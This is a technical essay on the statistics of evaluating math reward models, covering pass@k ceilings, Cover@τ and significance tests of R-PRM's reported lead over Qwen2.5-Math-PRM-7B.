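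This doesn't show that the model guessed, since a random guesser would score about 25% on the vote, not 73.8%. The figures also don't fit a model that always answered some questions correctly and guessed at random on the rest. To score 73.8% on the vote, such a model would have to always answer about 65% of the questions correctly, and its pass@8 would then be 96.5%. The real model's pass@8 was lower, probably because it often repeated the same wrong option. But a random guesser could almost match this ceiling, so we can learn very little from it about how many questions a better reward model could get right.

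MMLU STEM also raises the average gap between the vote and pass@8. Its gap of 16.7 points is the largest of the seven benchmarks and makes up 28% of their combined total. Without it, the average falls from about 8.4 points to 7.1.

A better policy model can have a lower pass@k ceiling than a random guesser. On GPQA-Diamond, another set of four-option questions, the 35B model in Hu's test had a pass@5 of 50.7% because it usually gave the same letter five times. Five random guesses would have included the correct answer 76.3% of the time.

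The next table gives pass@k for random guessing with different numbers of equally likely answers.

| Possible answers | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 90.0% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 23.8% | 66.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 22.6% | 64.1% |

The row with 30 answers comes from *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025), which tested a 7B Qwen model on generated probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 samples per problem, the model's pass@k reached 100%.

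AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing adds less than a percentage point at k = 8. But policy models can guess much better than chance. Mang and colleagues had their 4B model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. Across four benchmarks, these included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of the problems. For an AIME-style answer, 64 different random numbers would include the correct one 6.4% of the time.

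On one AIME problem, the list included the correct answer, 809, along with 807, 808 and 810. Mang and colleagues think the model remembered some answers from its training data, though they say their evidence is only a correlation. When the model had jumped to a correct result with no valid derivation, the answer was on the list 83% of the time, compared with 63% for other kinds of false positive. Open-answer problems therefore prevent most blind guessing, but not recall or informed guessing.

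### Rare successes and reliable ones

A policy model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and one that solves it every time both have a pass@k close to 1 when k is large enough. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ to distinguish them. It measures the share of problems that a model has at least a τ chance of solving with a single sample. Cover@0.8, for example, counts only problems that the model gets right at least 80% of the time.

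They compare two imaginary models. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the others.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@8 | 99.6% | 50% |
| Cover@0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| Cover@0.8 | 0% | 50% |

In a best-of-8 test, almost every pool from model A would contain both correct and incorrect answers, and a reward model could raise the score by up to 49.6 points. No pool from model B would contain both, so every reward model would score 50%. Pass@1 alone would not show this difference, and pass@8 alone would make A look like the better model, although only B solves any problem reliably.

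Pass@k is in fact a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ. The proof starts with one problem that the policy model solves with probability p. The chance that at least one of k samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is 0 at p = 0, and its derivative is k(1 − p)^(k−1), so

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ, with τ running from 0 to p.

The integral can run all the way to 1 if the integrand includes a factor that is 1 when τ ≤ p and 0 otherwise. The average of this factor over all problems is the share of problems with p ≥ τ, which is Cover@τ. Averaging both sides therefore gives

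pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

The weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) form a probability distribution, Beta(1, k). At k = 1 they are all equal, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight moves towards low values of τ. The share below any τ is 1 − (1 − τ)^k, so 83% of the weight is below τ = 0.2 at k = 8, and 92% is below τ = 0.01 at k = 256. A pass@256 score therefore depends almost entirely on whether the policy model succeeds at least once in a hundred attempts.

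We can check the formula with Model A, whose Cover@τ is 1 up to τ = 0.5 and 0 above that. Its pass@8 is therefore the weight below τ = 0.5, which is 1 − 0.5^8, or 99.6%.

Dragoi and colleagues found similar trade-offs in real models. They trained the same 7B model with several kinds of reinforcement learning, including GRPO and KL-Cov, and tested the resulting models on integration problems. The GRPO model had a pass@1 of 59.7%, slightly ahead of the KL-Cov model's 58.6%. It also led on Cover@0.2, 66.0% to 62.0%, but the KL-Cov model led on Cover@0.8, 56.3% to 48.7%.

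Cover@τ needs many samples per problem, because the tester has to estimate how often the policy model solves each one. With eight samples, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time has a 19% chance of getting two or more correct samples and wrongly counting towards Cover@0.2.

It is also not obvious that rare successes should count for less when testing a reward model. A verifier is most useful when the majority answer is wrong, and pass@k counts those problems. But pass@8 doesn't show how difficult each choice is. A tester who has saved the pools can show this by reporting how many contain one correct solution, two, and so on up to eight.

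### A selector that knows the answer

Only a selector with access to the correct answers is guaranteed to reach pass@k, so even a very good reward model may fall short of it.

Suppose a reward model scores a correct solution above an incorrect one 80% of the time, and that correct and incorrect solutions have normally distributed scores with the same spread. If four of eight candidates are correct, the model picks a correct one 89% of the time. With two correct candidates, this drops to 68%, and with only one, to 45%. Pass@8 is 1 in all three cases. To pick a single correct candidate out of eight 90% of the time, the model would have to score a correct solution above an incorrect one about 98% of the time.

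Better training could in principle close that part of the gap. Guesses and false positives are harder to deal with. If a policy model guesses at random on four-option questions and invents a justification each time, the reasoning in its correct solutions is no better than in the rest. A reward model that judged reasoning perfectly would therefore pick a correct solution only 25% of the time, against a ceiling of 90.0%. It could do better only by working out the answer itself, which may be useful but is solving problems rather than checking solutions.

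Imperfect verifiers also limit what extra samples can achieve. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* analyses systems that keep sampling until a solution passes a verifier, such as a set of unit tests for a program. Suppose that 20% of samples are correct, and that the verifier accepts all of these and 10% of the incorrect ones. Out of 100 samples, it accepts 20 correct and 8 incorrect ones, so an accepted solution is correct 71% of the time. Further sampling makes it more likely that some solution will pass, but the 71% stays the same, even as pass@k rises from 83% at k = 8 to 99.9% at k = 32.

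That calculation applies to a verifier that only accepts or rejects. A reward model with graded scores could do better by choosing the best of the accepted solutions, if its scores still separate correct solutions from incorrect ones in that group. In either case, a growing gap between pass@k and a selector's score doesn't show that a better selector could close it.

### Ceilings that hide less

One way to improve the ceiling is to check the policy model's reasoning as well as its final answer. Dragoi and colleagues mention CoT-Pass@K, which Wen and colleagues proposed in 2025 and which requires both to be correct. The stricter pass@N that Mang and colleagues used works much the same way.

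A person or model has to check the solutions, and the judge's mistakes add up as k grows. Suppose a pool contains no sound solution and the judge wrongly accepts 10% of false positives. The problem then counts as solved 10% of the time if the pool has one false positive, and 65% of the time if it has ten and the judge's mistakes are independent. In the test by Mang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed well with human experts, with an F1 score of 0.90 (a measure that combines the share of false positives it caught with the share of its flags that were correct). But even a judge this good is less reliable over 1,024 samples than over 8.

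Wang and colleagues had less success with automatic judges. Neither the open models they tried nor GPT-4o detected false positives well on their 453 hand-graded solutions. They also found that reasoning models, which think at length before writing an answer, were hard to grade. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B often left so much out of its written solutions that graders could hardly check them. In two of its 69 correct answers, the written solution contained an error that the thinking before it did not. A tester therefore has to decide whether the thinking or the written solution counts as the reasoning.

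People can check the solutions by hand when the pools are small. In the AIME 2024 test by She and colleagues, only 10 of the 30 problems had a correct answer among the eight samples, so there were at most 80 solutions to read. A grader can also stop at the first sound solution to each problem, since one is enough to count that problem toward the ceiling.

Another remedy is to keep k moderate. In *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) defend pass@k as a measure of whether a policy model can find a solution at all, even a rare one, while pass@1 reflects what a user gets from a single query. They warn that a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to hit the right answer and makes models harder to tell apart, and recommend values from 2 to 32.

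That range suits problems with open answers, but it is too generous for multiple choice. Le and colleagues report pass@32 on GPQA-Diamond, where their models scored between 50.5% and 84.9%. Guessing at random among the four options would score 99.99%. A higher pass@32 on such questions could come from better reasoning or just from more varied answers. A tester can at least report the pass@k of random guessing next to the model's, or leave these questions out of the average ceiling.

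Proof problems avoid lucky answers because the grade depends on the argument. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) built a ceiling from human grades in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. They had OpenAI's o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems from 2025, and three experts graded all 464 proofs from 0 to 7. The ceiling is the grade of the best proof for each problem, averaged over the 29 problems.

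| Selection from 16 proofs | Average human grade, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Evaluator that only labels proofs correct or incorrect | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader, which gives grades from 0 to 7 | 4.14 |
| Best proof according to the human grades | 4.62 |

The ceiling of 4.62 provides information that pass@16 often doesn't. o3's best proofs averaged well below full marks, so even perfect selection could not have solved the remaining problems. Partial credit also shows how much a poor choice lowers the score. A selector that picks a proof worth 5 when another is worth 7 loses two points rather than all credit for the problem.

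Ma and colleagues report that ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the simpler evaluator and the ceiling. This figure is measured from a weak evaluator, so it differs from the share recovered as defined earlier, which is measured from a random pick. ProofGrader, which is itself based on o3, also had a reference solution and a marking scheme for every problem, and a version without them did much worse. A deployed reward model wouldn't have this help, so 4.14 is a poor guide to what it could achieve on new problems.

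Human grades also contain errors, and taking the highest of 16 tends to select grades that are too generous. If 16 proofs all deserved a 3 and the grading errors had a standard deviation of half a point, the highest grade would average about 3.9. A second grader can reduce this bias by marking the winning proofs independently, if the ceiling is then based on the second grades. In the test by Ma and colleagues, two experts graded half of the proofs for each problem and settled their disagreements by discussion.

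## Deciding whether one reward model beats another

She et al. based their claim that R-PRM is the state of the art on its leads over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which were 1.6 points in best-of-8 and 2.6 points in greedy search. Their tables contain enough information to check whether leads this large could be due to chance.

### From percentages to problems

The check starts by converting percentages back into numbers of problems. She et al. drew 200 problems each from OlympiadBench and College Math, and their percentages for Minerva Math are consistent with its usual 272 problems. The counts below are computed from their tables. "Qwen" stands for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

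| Benchmark | Problems | maj@8 | Best-of-8, R-PRM | Best-of-8, Qwen | Greedy search, R-PRM | Greedy search, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 23 | 25 | 22 | 28 | 24 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 398 | 411 | 410 | 400 | 405 |
| OlympiadBench | 200 | 94 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 87 |
| College Math | 200 | 83 | 82 | 87 | 79 | 78 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 116 | 120 | 117 | 118 | 110 |
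| Total | 1,242 | 720 | 740 | 737 | 723 | 709 |
| Macro-average | | 48.0% | 49.6% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 46.8% |

In best-of-8, R-PRM solved three more problems than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B out of 1,242, a lead of 0.24 points. Its lead in the macro-average is 1.6 points because every benchmark gets the same weight. One AIME problem moves the macro-average by 0.56 points, and one MATH-500 problem by 0.03. R-PRM's one extra problem on AIME and three on AMC add 1.8 points, more than its entire macro-average lead. On the other four benchmarks together, R-PRM solved one problem fewer.

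The greedy search lead is larger, at 14 problems and 2.6 points, but AMC again accounts for most of the points, with four problems contributing 1.7. R-PRM also solved only three more problems in greedy search than majority voting did without a reward model.

The choice of average also changes which reward models beat the vote. In best-of-8, only R-PRM had a higher macro-average than the vote. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B solved 17 more problems than the vote, and Skywork-PRM-7B solved 3 more, although Skywork's macro-average was a point lower than the vote's.

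Both averages are valid. The macro-average suits a tester who thinks the six benchmarks measure equally important skills, whereas a plain count gives MATH-500 40% of the weight just because it is the largest set. But the macro-average is noisier. A tester who looks at both and reports the more flattering one gives a reward model two chances to win, so it is best to choose one in advance and report the counts as well.

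### The precision of a single score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of similar problems. The score then estimates how the system would do on that population. If the system solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

About 95% of the time, the score will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. R-PRM's best-of-8 scores have these standard errors:

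| Benchmark | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 7.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| MATH-500 | 82.2 | 1.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 48.0 | 3.5 |
| College Math | 41.0 | 3.5 |
| Minerva Math | 44.1 | 3.0 |

R-PRM's score of 20% on AIME 2024 has a 95% interval from about 6% to 34%. The macro-average has a standard error of 2.0 points. AIME and AMC contribute 75% of its variance, though they contain fewer than 6% of the problems.

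The formula assumes that errors in the score follow a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for small test sets. A model that solves none of 30 problems gets a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that it would fail on every other problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals based on this assumption for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. The intervals still give a rough idea of the size of the uncertainty on AIME and AMC.

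### Counting only the disagreements

Comparing two separate confidence intervals wastes information when both reward models were tested on the same problems. The difference in their accuracy depends only on the problems where one model led to a correct answer and the other didn't. In best-of-8, the pools for those problems always contain both correct and incorrect answers.

The paired exact test, also called the sign test, uses only these disagreements. If the reward models are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that such tosses would give a result at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

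Suppose one reward model solves three problems that the other misses, and the other solves none that the first misses. If the two were equally good, all three problems would favor the same model with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, so this result is compatible with equal ability. The probability is 0.0625 for five to zero and 0.031 for six to zero. A net lead of fewer than six problems therefore can't reach the 5% level, however large the benchmark is. If the other model also wins some problems, the lead must be larger.

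| Problems only B solved | Problems only A must solve for p < 0.05 | Net lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 10 | 23 | 13 |
| 50 | 73 | 23 |

R-PRM's three-problem lead in best-of-8 fails this test whatever the individual choices were. R-PRM came out eight problems ahead over four benchmarks and five behind on College Math, so there were at least 13 disagreements. An eight-to-five split gives a p-value of 0.58. Any further disagreements would have to split evenly to keep the lead at three, which would only raise the p-value. If both PRMs chose from the same pools, there were at most 235 disagreements, which would give a p-value of about 0.90.

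The same test does separate R-PRM from weaker PRMs. R-PRM solved 73 more problems than Math-Shepherd-7B, and the p-value is below 0.0001 even if the two disagreed as often as the pass@8 counts allow, with disagreements split 189 to 116 in R-PRM's favor. R-PRM's lead of 20 over the majority vote is less clear. It is significant only if the two disagreed on no more than about 90 problems, and She et al. would need to publish the individual choices to settle this.

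On AIME 2024, the largest gap between any two of the ten PRMs is four problems, so this benchmark can't show a significant difference between them.

### A lead of fourteen in greedy search

A lead of at least six problems is necessary for significance but not sufficient, so the 14-problem lead in greedy search may or may not be significant. It is significant only if the two searches disagree on at most 44 of the 1,242 problems. With 44 disagreements, the split would be 29 wins against 15 losses (p = 0.049).

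Two searches are unlikely to agree on every problem, because each samples its own steps and the results vary even when the reward model stays the same. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a way to estimate how much they disagree. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference between two models on the same problems is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score.

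This rule comes from a simple statistical model. Let u be the chance that a model solves a given problem. Two models with the same u that answer independently will disagree with probability 2u(1 − u). Wang found that u roughly follows a U-shaped distribution, Beta(p, 1 − p), where p is the model's average accuracy. This means the model solves most problems either nearly always or nearly never. Under this distribution, the average of 2u(1 − u) is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a single right-or-wrong result. For example, two such models with 80% accuracy would disagree on 16% of the problems.

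Applied benchmark by benchmark, the rule gives a standard error of about 16 problems for the difference between the two searches. The lead of 14 problems is therefore 0.87 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.38. Wang compared separate language models, whereas these two searches share a policy model and may disagree less often. But the rule implies about 257 disagreements, and the lead would be significant only with 44 or fewer, so the conclusion would change only if the rule were very far off.

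### Noise from the problems and noise from the draw

One reward model can score higher than another by chance, either because the benchmark happens to contain problems that suit it or because the policy model happens to write solutions that suit it. The variance of a score is the sum of the variances from these two sources. Miller writes the first as the variance across problems of the average result on each problem, and the second as the average variance between repeated attempts at the same problem. Wang calls them data noise and prediction noise.

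*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports the variation between repeated attempts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the policy model in the test by She and colleagues. The model was run ten times on AIME and AMC and three times on MATH-500, with one solution per problem in each run. The last two columns below are calculated from these results.

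| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Full standard error of one run | Part due to the choice of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.8 | 4.8 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| MATH-500 | 77.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The square of the full standard error is the sum of the squares of its two parts, the variation between runs and the variation from the choice of problems. Someone who reran the AIME test many times and reported only the spread of the scores would give an error of 3.2 points, but the full standard error for one run is 6.0, because rerunning the same 30 problems doesn't show how the model would do on another 30.

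Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks, with the standard deviation reported beside the mean. They followed this advice when retesting models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B by reinforcement learning. Gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench had been reported for the Open-RS models, but they showed no significant improvement in the retest.

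The draw affects the pass@8 ceiling too. If the policy model solves a problem 10% of the time, at least one of eight samples is correct with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, so the problem counts towards the ceiling in 57% of draws. If a benchmark had ten such problems, an average of 5.7 would count, with a standard deviation of 1.6. On a 30-problem benchmark, that variation alone would give the ceiling a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. A reward model that is good at recognising rare correct solutions scores higher for it only when the draw includes some.

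Giving both reward models the same pools removes part of this noise. In Miller's formula for paired comparisons, the two systems answer independently and share only the difficulty of the problems. Reward models that choose from the same pool also share the candidates, so the difference between their results should vary less than the formula predicts, an advantage that greedy search doesn't have.

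It is safer to rescore every competing reward model on the tester's own pools than to copy scores from another paper, because copied scores come from different pools and often different settings. She and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 73.0% on MATH-500 at a temperature of 1, while Hochlehnert and colleagues got 77.1% from the same model with tuned settings. Hochlehnert's team also found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024 when they ran the same model on different computer clusters. When they changed only the evaluation software, one 7B model fell from 22.2% to 17.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, since the scores were averages over three runs and 4.5 points is about 1.7 standard errors, judging by the model's spread in their other tests. Even so, the drop is nearly three times the lead that She and colleagues reported in best-of-8.

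### Averaging over many pools

The tester can reduce noise from sampling candidate answers by testing each reward model on several pools of answers per problem and averaging the results. This does not reduce noise from the choice of problems.

Suppose two reward models each choose from the same five independent pools of eight answers for each of 500 problems. For each pool, the difference between their scores is +1, 0 or −1. Each problem's average difference over its five pools has a variance of 0.030 across problems. Within a problem, the variance of the differences from pool to pool is 0.080 on average.

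Five pools don't remove all the noise from the draw, so the first figure still includes a fifth of the 0.080. Subtracting that fifth leaves 0.030 − 0.016 = 0.014 for the choice of problems. Wang recommends this correction whenever there are few samples per problem. In a test on MATH-500 with five samples per problem, the estimated variance was off by about 70% without the correction, and adding problems did not reduce the error.

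The standard error of the difference between the reward models now depends on the number of pools.

| Pools of eight per problem | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √((0.014 + 0.080)/500) | 1.4 points |
| 5 | √((0.014 + 0.016)/500) | 0.8 points |
| 20 | √((0.014 + 0.004)/500) | 0.6 points |
| Unlimited | √(0.014/500) | 0.5 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few pools. With real models the gain varies, but Wang found that in paired comparisons the draw usually added more noise than the choice of problems. On MATH-500, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half that from the draw. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

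A tester who has 64 scored samples per problem can use the best-of-n formula given earlier instead of drawing separate pools.

### Bootstrapping over problems

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of almost any average, including a macro-average, by repeatedly resampling the tester's own data. To compare two reward models, the tester would:

1. Draw problems at random from each benchmark, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some problems appear twice or more and others not at all.
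2. Look up how each reward model did on the drawn problems, keeping the two results for a problem together.
3. Calculate the difference between the two macro-averages.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If each problem has one pool, this interval already covers both kinds of noise, because the recorded results include the randomness of drawing that pool. If the results are averages over many pools, the interval is narrower and describes those averages.

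The tester can isolate the noise from drawing solutions by keeping the problems fixed and repeatedly drawing groups of eight from each problem's larger pool. Montgomery and colleagues calculated their narrow AIME intervals this way. Each pool needs more than eight solutions, because redrawing eight from eight with replacement would leave out a pool's only correct solution (7/8)⁸ = 34% of the time, making the pass@8 ceiling too low.

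Wang shows that the bootstrap, the sign test and the standard error of the paired difference give nearly the same answer when each result is either right or wrong. All three depend on D, the number of problems on which the two models disagree, and the standard error of the lead is about √D problems. If R-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B disagreed on 10% of the problems in every benchmark, which is within the limits worked out above, there would be 124 disagreements and a standard error of 11 problems. The macro-average difference would have a standard error of 1.4 points, giving a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.4 around the published lead of 1.6.

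All of these methods treat problems as independent. Miller warns that this fails when a benchmark contains groups of related questions. MGSM, for example, has 250 problems, each in ten languages, and treating its 2,500 questions as independent made the standard error too small by a factor of almost two. The same error can occur when two reward models are tested on 500 problems with three policy models, which gives 1,500 comparisons but only 500 independent problems. The bootstrap should resample whole problems and keep all three comparisons for each.

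### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian method starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown success rate, and updates it with the results. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes ranking language models this way instead of by pass@k. Its prior is usually uniform, which treats all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c correct answers in N samples, the estimated success rate is then (c + 1)/(N + 2). In the pencil problem, with three of eight correct, this gives 4/10, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates across problems.

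With a uniform prior, the Bayesian estimate ranks models in exactly the same order as pass@1, but it also gives a usable measure of uncertainty even with few samples. Hariri and colleagues also found that rankings by pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 took longer to settle. They ranked eleven models with up to 80 samples per problem, using the order after all 80 as the reference. On the HMMT 2025 competition problems, the Bayesian ranking settled after 44 samples on average, and the fastest of the pass@k rankings after about 70. On AIME 2025, even the Bayesian ranking did not always settle within 80. The comparison partly favours pass@1, because the reference order is based on pass@1 and pass@8 measures something different. But pass@k also makes poorer use of the data, because it hardly distinguishes five correct samples from eight.

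In a simulation with 30 problems, two models had true success rates averaging 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 samples per problem, the better model came out ahead 84% of the time. Raising this to 95% took about 199 samples per problem. Even then, the comparison only indicates which model is better on these 30 problems. The reported intervals shrink towards zero width as the number of samples increases, so they leave out the noise from the choice of problems.

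The uniform prior works poorly when the method is applied to the pass@8 ceiling. For a problem with no correct solution among eight samples, it predicts a 47% chance that the next eight will include one. She and colleagues had 20 such problems on AIME 2024, so the prediction would add about nine problems to the expected ceiling for a new draw, nearly doubling the ten they observed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* suggests a hierarchical model as the remedy, which estimates how success rates vary across the whole benchmark, so many failures lower the estimate for each failed problem.

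*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses the estimates to assign each new sample to the problem whose outcome is least certain. To compare reward models this way, a tester would draw few extra pools for problems that both models always solve and many for problems where the winner keeps changing. The tester must then average within each problem before averaging over problems, or the uncertain problems will dominate the score because they have more pools.

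It also describes two chat models that appeared tied on a benchmark called MT-Bench. Evaluators preferred each about half the time, but repeated sampling showed that each was reliably better on a different set of prompts. A close total such as 740 to 737 might likewise hide real strengths on different kinds of problem. R-PRM was three problems ahead on AMC and five behind on College Math, but neither difference reaches six, so we can't tell from the published results whether it has such strengths either.

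### Picking the best of many

R-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B were the two highest scorers out of ten, and the highest of ten scores is partly due to luck. The calculations so far have assumed that the two models were picked before the test, so they don't account for this luck.

Suppose ten reward models are equally good, and any two of them disagree on 10% of 1,242 problems. Each model's total then varies independently with a standard deviation of about 8 problems. On average, the highest of the ten totals would be 12 problems above the mean (1.54 standard deviations) and the second highest 8 problems above it (1.00 standard deviations), a lead of about four problems. R-PRM led by three. The ten real PRMs were clearly not all equally good, but the gap between the top two is no larger than chance would produce if they were.

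Testing many pairs creates false positives in the same way. Ten reward models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For ten comparisons with the majority vote, each p-value must be below 0.005, which requires at least nine wins with no losses instead of six. For all 45 pairs, it requires at least eleven wins with no losses. The correction is stricter than necessary when the comparisons overlap, as these do, but it is easy to apply to a published table.

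Choosing the rule for combining step scores after seeing the results has a similar effect. If three rules are equally good and their totals vary independently with a standard deviation of 4 problems, the highest total will on average be about 3.4 problems above the mean, which is more than R-PRM's lead. Rules applied to the same step scores often agree, so the real gain may be smaller. A tester who doesn't know which rule suits a PRM can choose one using half of the problems and report its score on the other half.

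Comparing more models also makes a full ranking harder to establish. When Hariri and colleagues raised the number of language models from 11 to 20, the ranking did not stabilize within 80 samples on any of their four benchmarks. They let models share a rank when the data can't separate them. If reward models were ranked this way, all ten PRMs would share first place on AIME 2024.

### How many problems a two-point difference needs

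A tester can work out before the test whether it is large enough. Let δ be the true difference between two reward models and q the share of problems on which they disagree. To detect the difference at the 5% level in 80% of tests, the number of problems must be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − δ²)/δ².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. This is Miller's sample-size formula, applied to right-or-wrong results with one pool per problem.

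| Share of problems with a disagreement | Problems needed for a 2-point difference | Problems needed for a 4-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 970 | 240 |
| 10% | 1,950 | 480 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 970 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of problems needed. A few pilot problems are enough to estimate q roughly, though nearly identical reward models will disagree less than very different ones. Miller's example, which uses somewhat different assumptions, needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, and he suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

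With 1,242 problems and disagreement on 10% of them, the test by She and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 2.5 percentage points in the share of problems solved. If R-PRM's true lead is 3 problems in 1,242, confirming it would take about 135,000 problems. Such a small lead would hardly matter to anyone choosing a reward model.

Extra pools can replace some of the problems. In the invented example with five pools, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 1,840 problems with one pool each, or 350 problems with 20 pools each. But the second option requires 56,000 sampled solutions, compared with 15,000 for the first. Adding problems is therefore better than adding pools when new problems are available. For AIME, which adds 30 problems a year, extra pools may be the only option.

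### When several small leads add up

A natural defence of results like R-PRM's is that leading on one benchmark after another is evidence that a reward model is better, even though each lead could be luck.

Wang recommends dividing the lead on each benchmark by its standard error to get a z-score, then adding the z-scores and dividing by the square root of their number. A lead of one standard error is unremarkable, with a p-value of 0.32, but six such leads on separate benchmarks give 6/√6 = 2.45, with a p-value of 0.014. This method also avoids the trouble with macro-averages, because a lead of four problems out of 40 counts for less when it is divided by the benchmark's noise of about three problems.

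R-PRM's leads over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B are not very consistent. In best-of-8 it was ahead on four benchmarks, level on one and behind on one. Two equally good reward models would produce a split at least as uneven as four to one 37.5% of the time. Greedy search gave the same split on different benchmarks. The z-scores below are for greedy search and use Wang's rule for the standard errors.

| Benchmark | R-PRM's lead in greedy search | Standard error | z-score |
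|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| AMC 2023 | 4 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500 | −5 | 8.9 | −0.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 6 | 7.1 | 0.9 |
| College Math | 1 | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| Minerva Math | 8 | 8.2 | 1.0 |

Together they give 1.14, with a p-value of 0.25. That is somewhat stronger than the 0.38 from the total number of problems, because equal weights give more influence to AMC and less to MATH-500. The evidence leans towards R-PRM in greedy search, but a lead this large would occur by chance in one in four comparisons.

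The two tests also aren't independent confirmations, because they use the same problems, and a benchmark that happens to suit R-PRM would help it in both. Joo and Klabjan's beam search beat best-of-n in all eight comparisons, but those comparisons aren't independent either. Eight independent wins out of eight would have a p-value of 0.008, whereas these came from only two sets of problems, each tested with two policy models and two budgets.

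Consistent results are most convincing when each one adds new problems and nobody chose the benchmarks after seeing the scores. An easy next step in comparing R-PRM with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B would be to run both on the OlympiadBench and College Math problems that She and colleagues left out of their random samples.

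## Whether a best-of-8 result predicts larger n

A test with enough problems can establish that one reward model chooses better than another from eight solutions per problem. Someone who plans to sample 64 also needs to know whether that model will still be ahead at n = 64 and whether the extra samples will help.

Pass@n can't fall as n grows, because extra samples never remove a correct solution from the pool, but best-of-n accuracy can rise, level off or fall. A larger pool tends to have more correct solutions and more wrong ones, so the top reward-model score in each group tends to go up. Best-of-n picks a correct solution only if the top correct score beats the top wrong one. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) starts from this observation.

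As n grows, the best-of-n result depends on a smaller group of high-scoring solutions. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work this out in *Whether or Where?* by ranking the chosen solution among all those the policy model might write. About half the time, the chosen solution is in the top 8% when n = 8 and in the top 1% when n = 64. If two reward models perform identically except on their top 1% of scores, their accuracies can differ by at most 7.7 points at n = 8 and 47 points at n = 64.

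### The ROC curve

A tester can turn any reward model into an accept-or-reject verifier by setting a threshold on its score. In the pencil problem, a threshold of 0.8 makes ORM A accept two of the three correct solutions and none of the five wrong ones. At 0.5 it accepts the same two correct solutions and three wrong ones, and at 0.4 it accepts all three correct solutions and four wrong ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of correct solutions accepted, T, against the share of wrong ones accepted, F, at every threshold. The strictest thresholds are at the bottom left and the loosest at the top right.

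The area under the curve is the probability that a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one. For ORM A this is 11 of 15 pairs, or 0.73. For ORM B it is 5 of 15, or 0.33, which is worse than chance.

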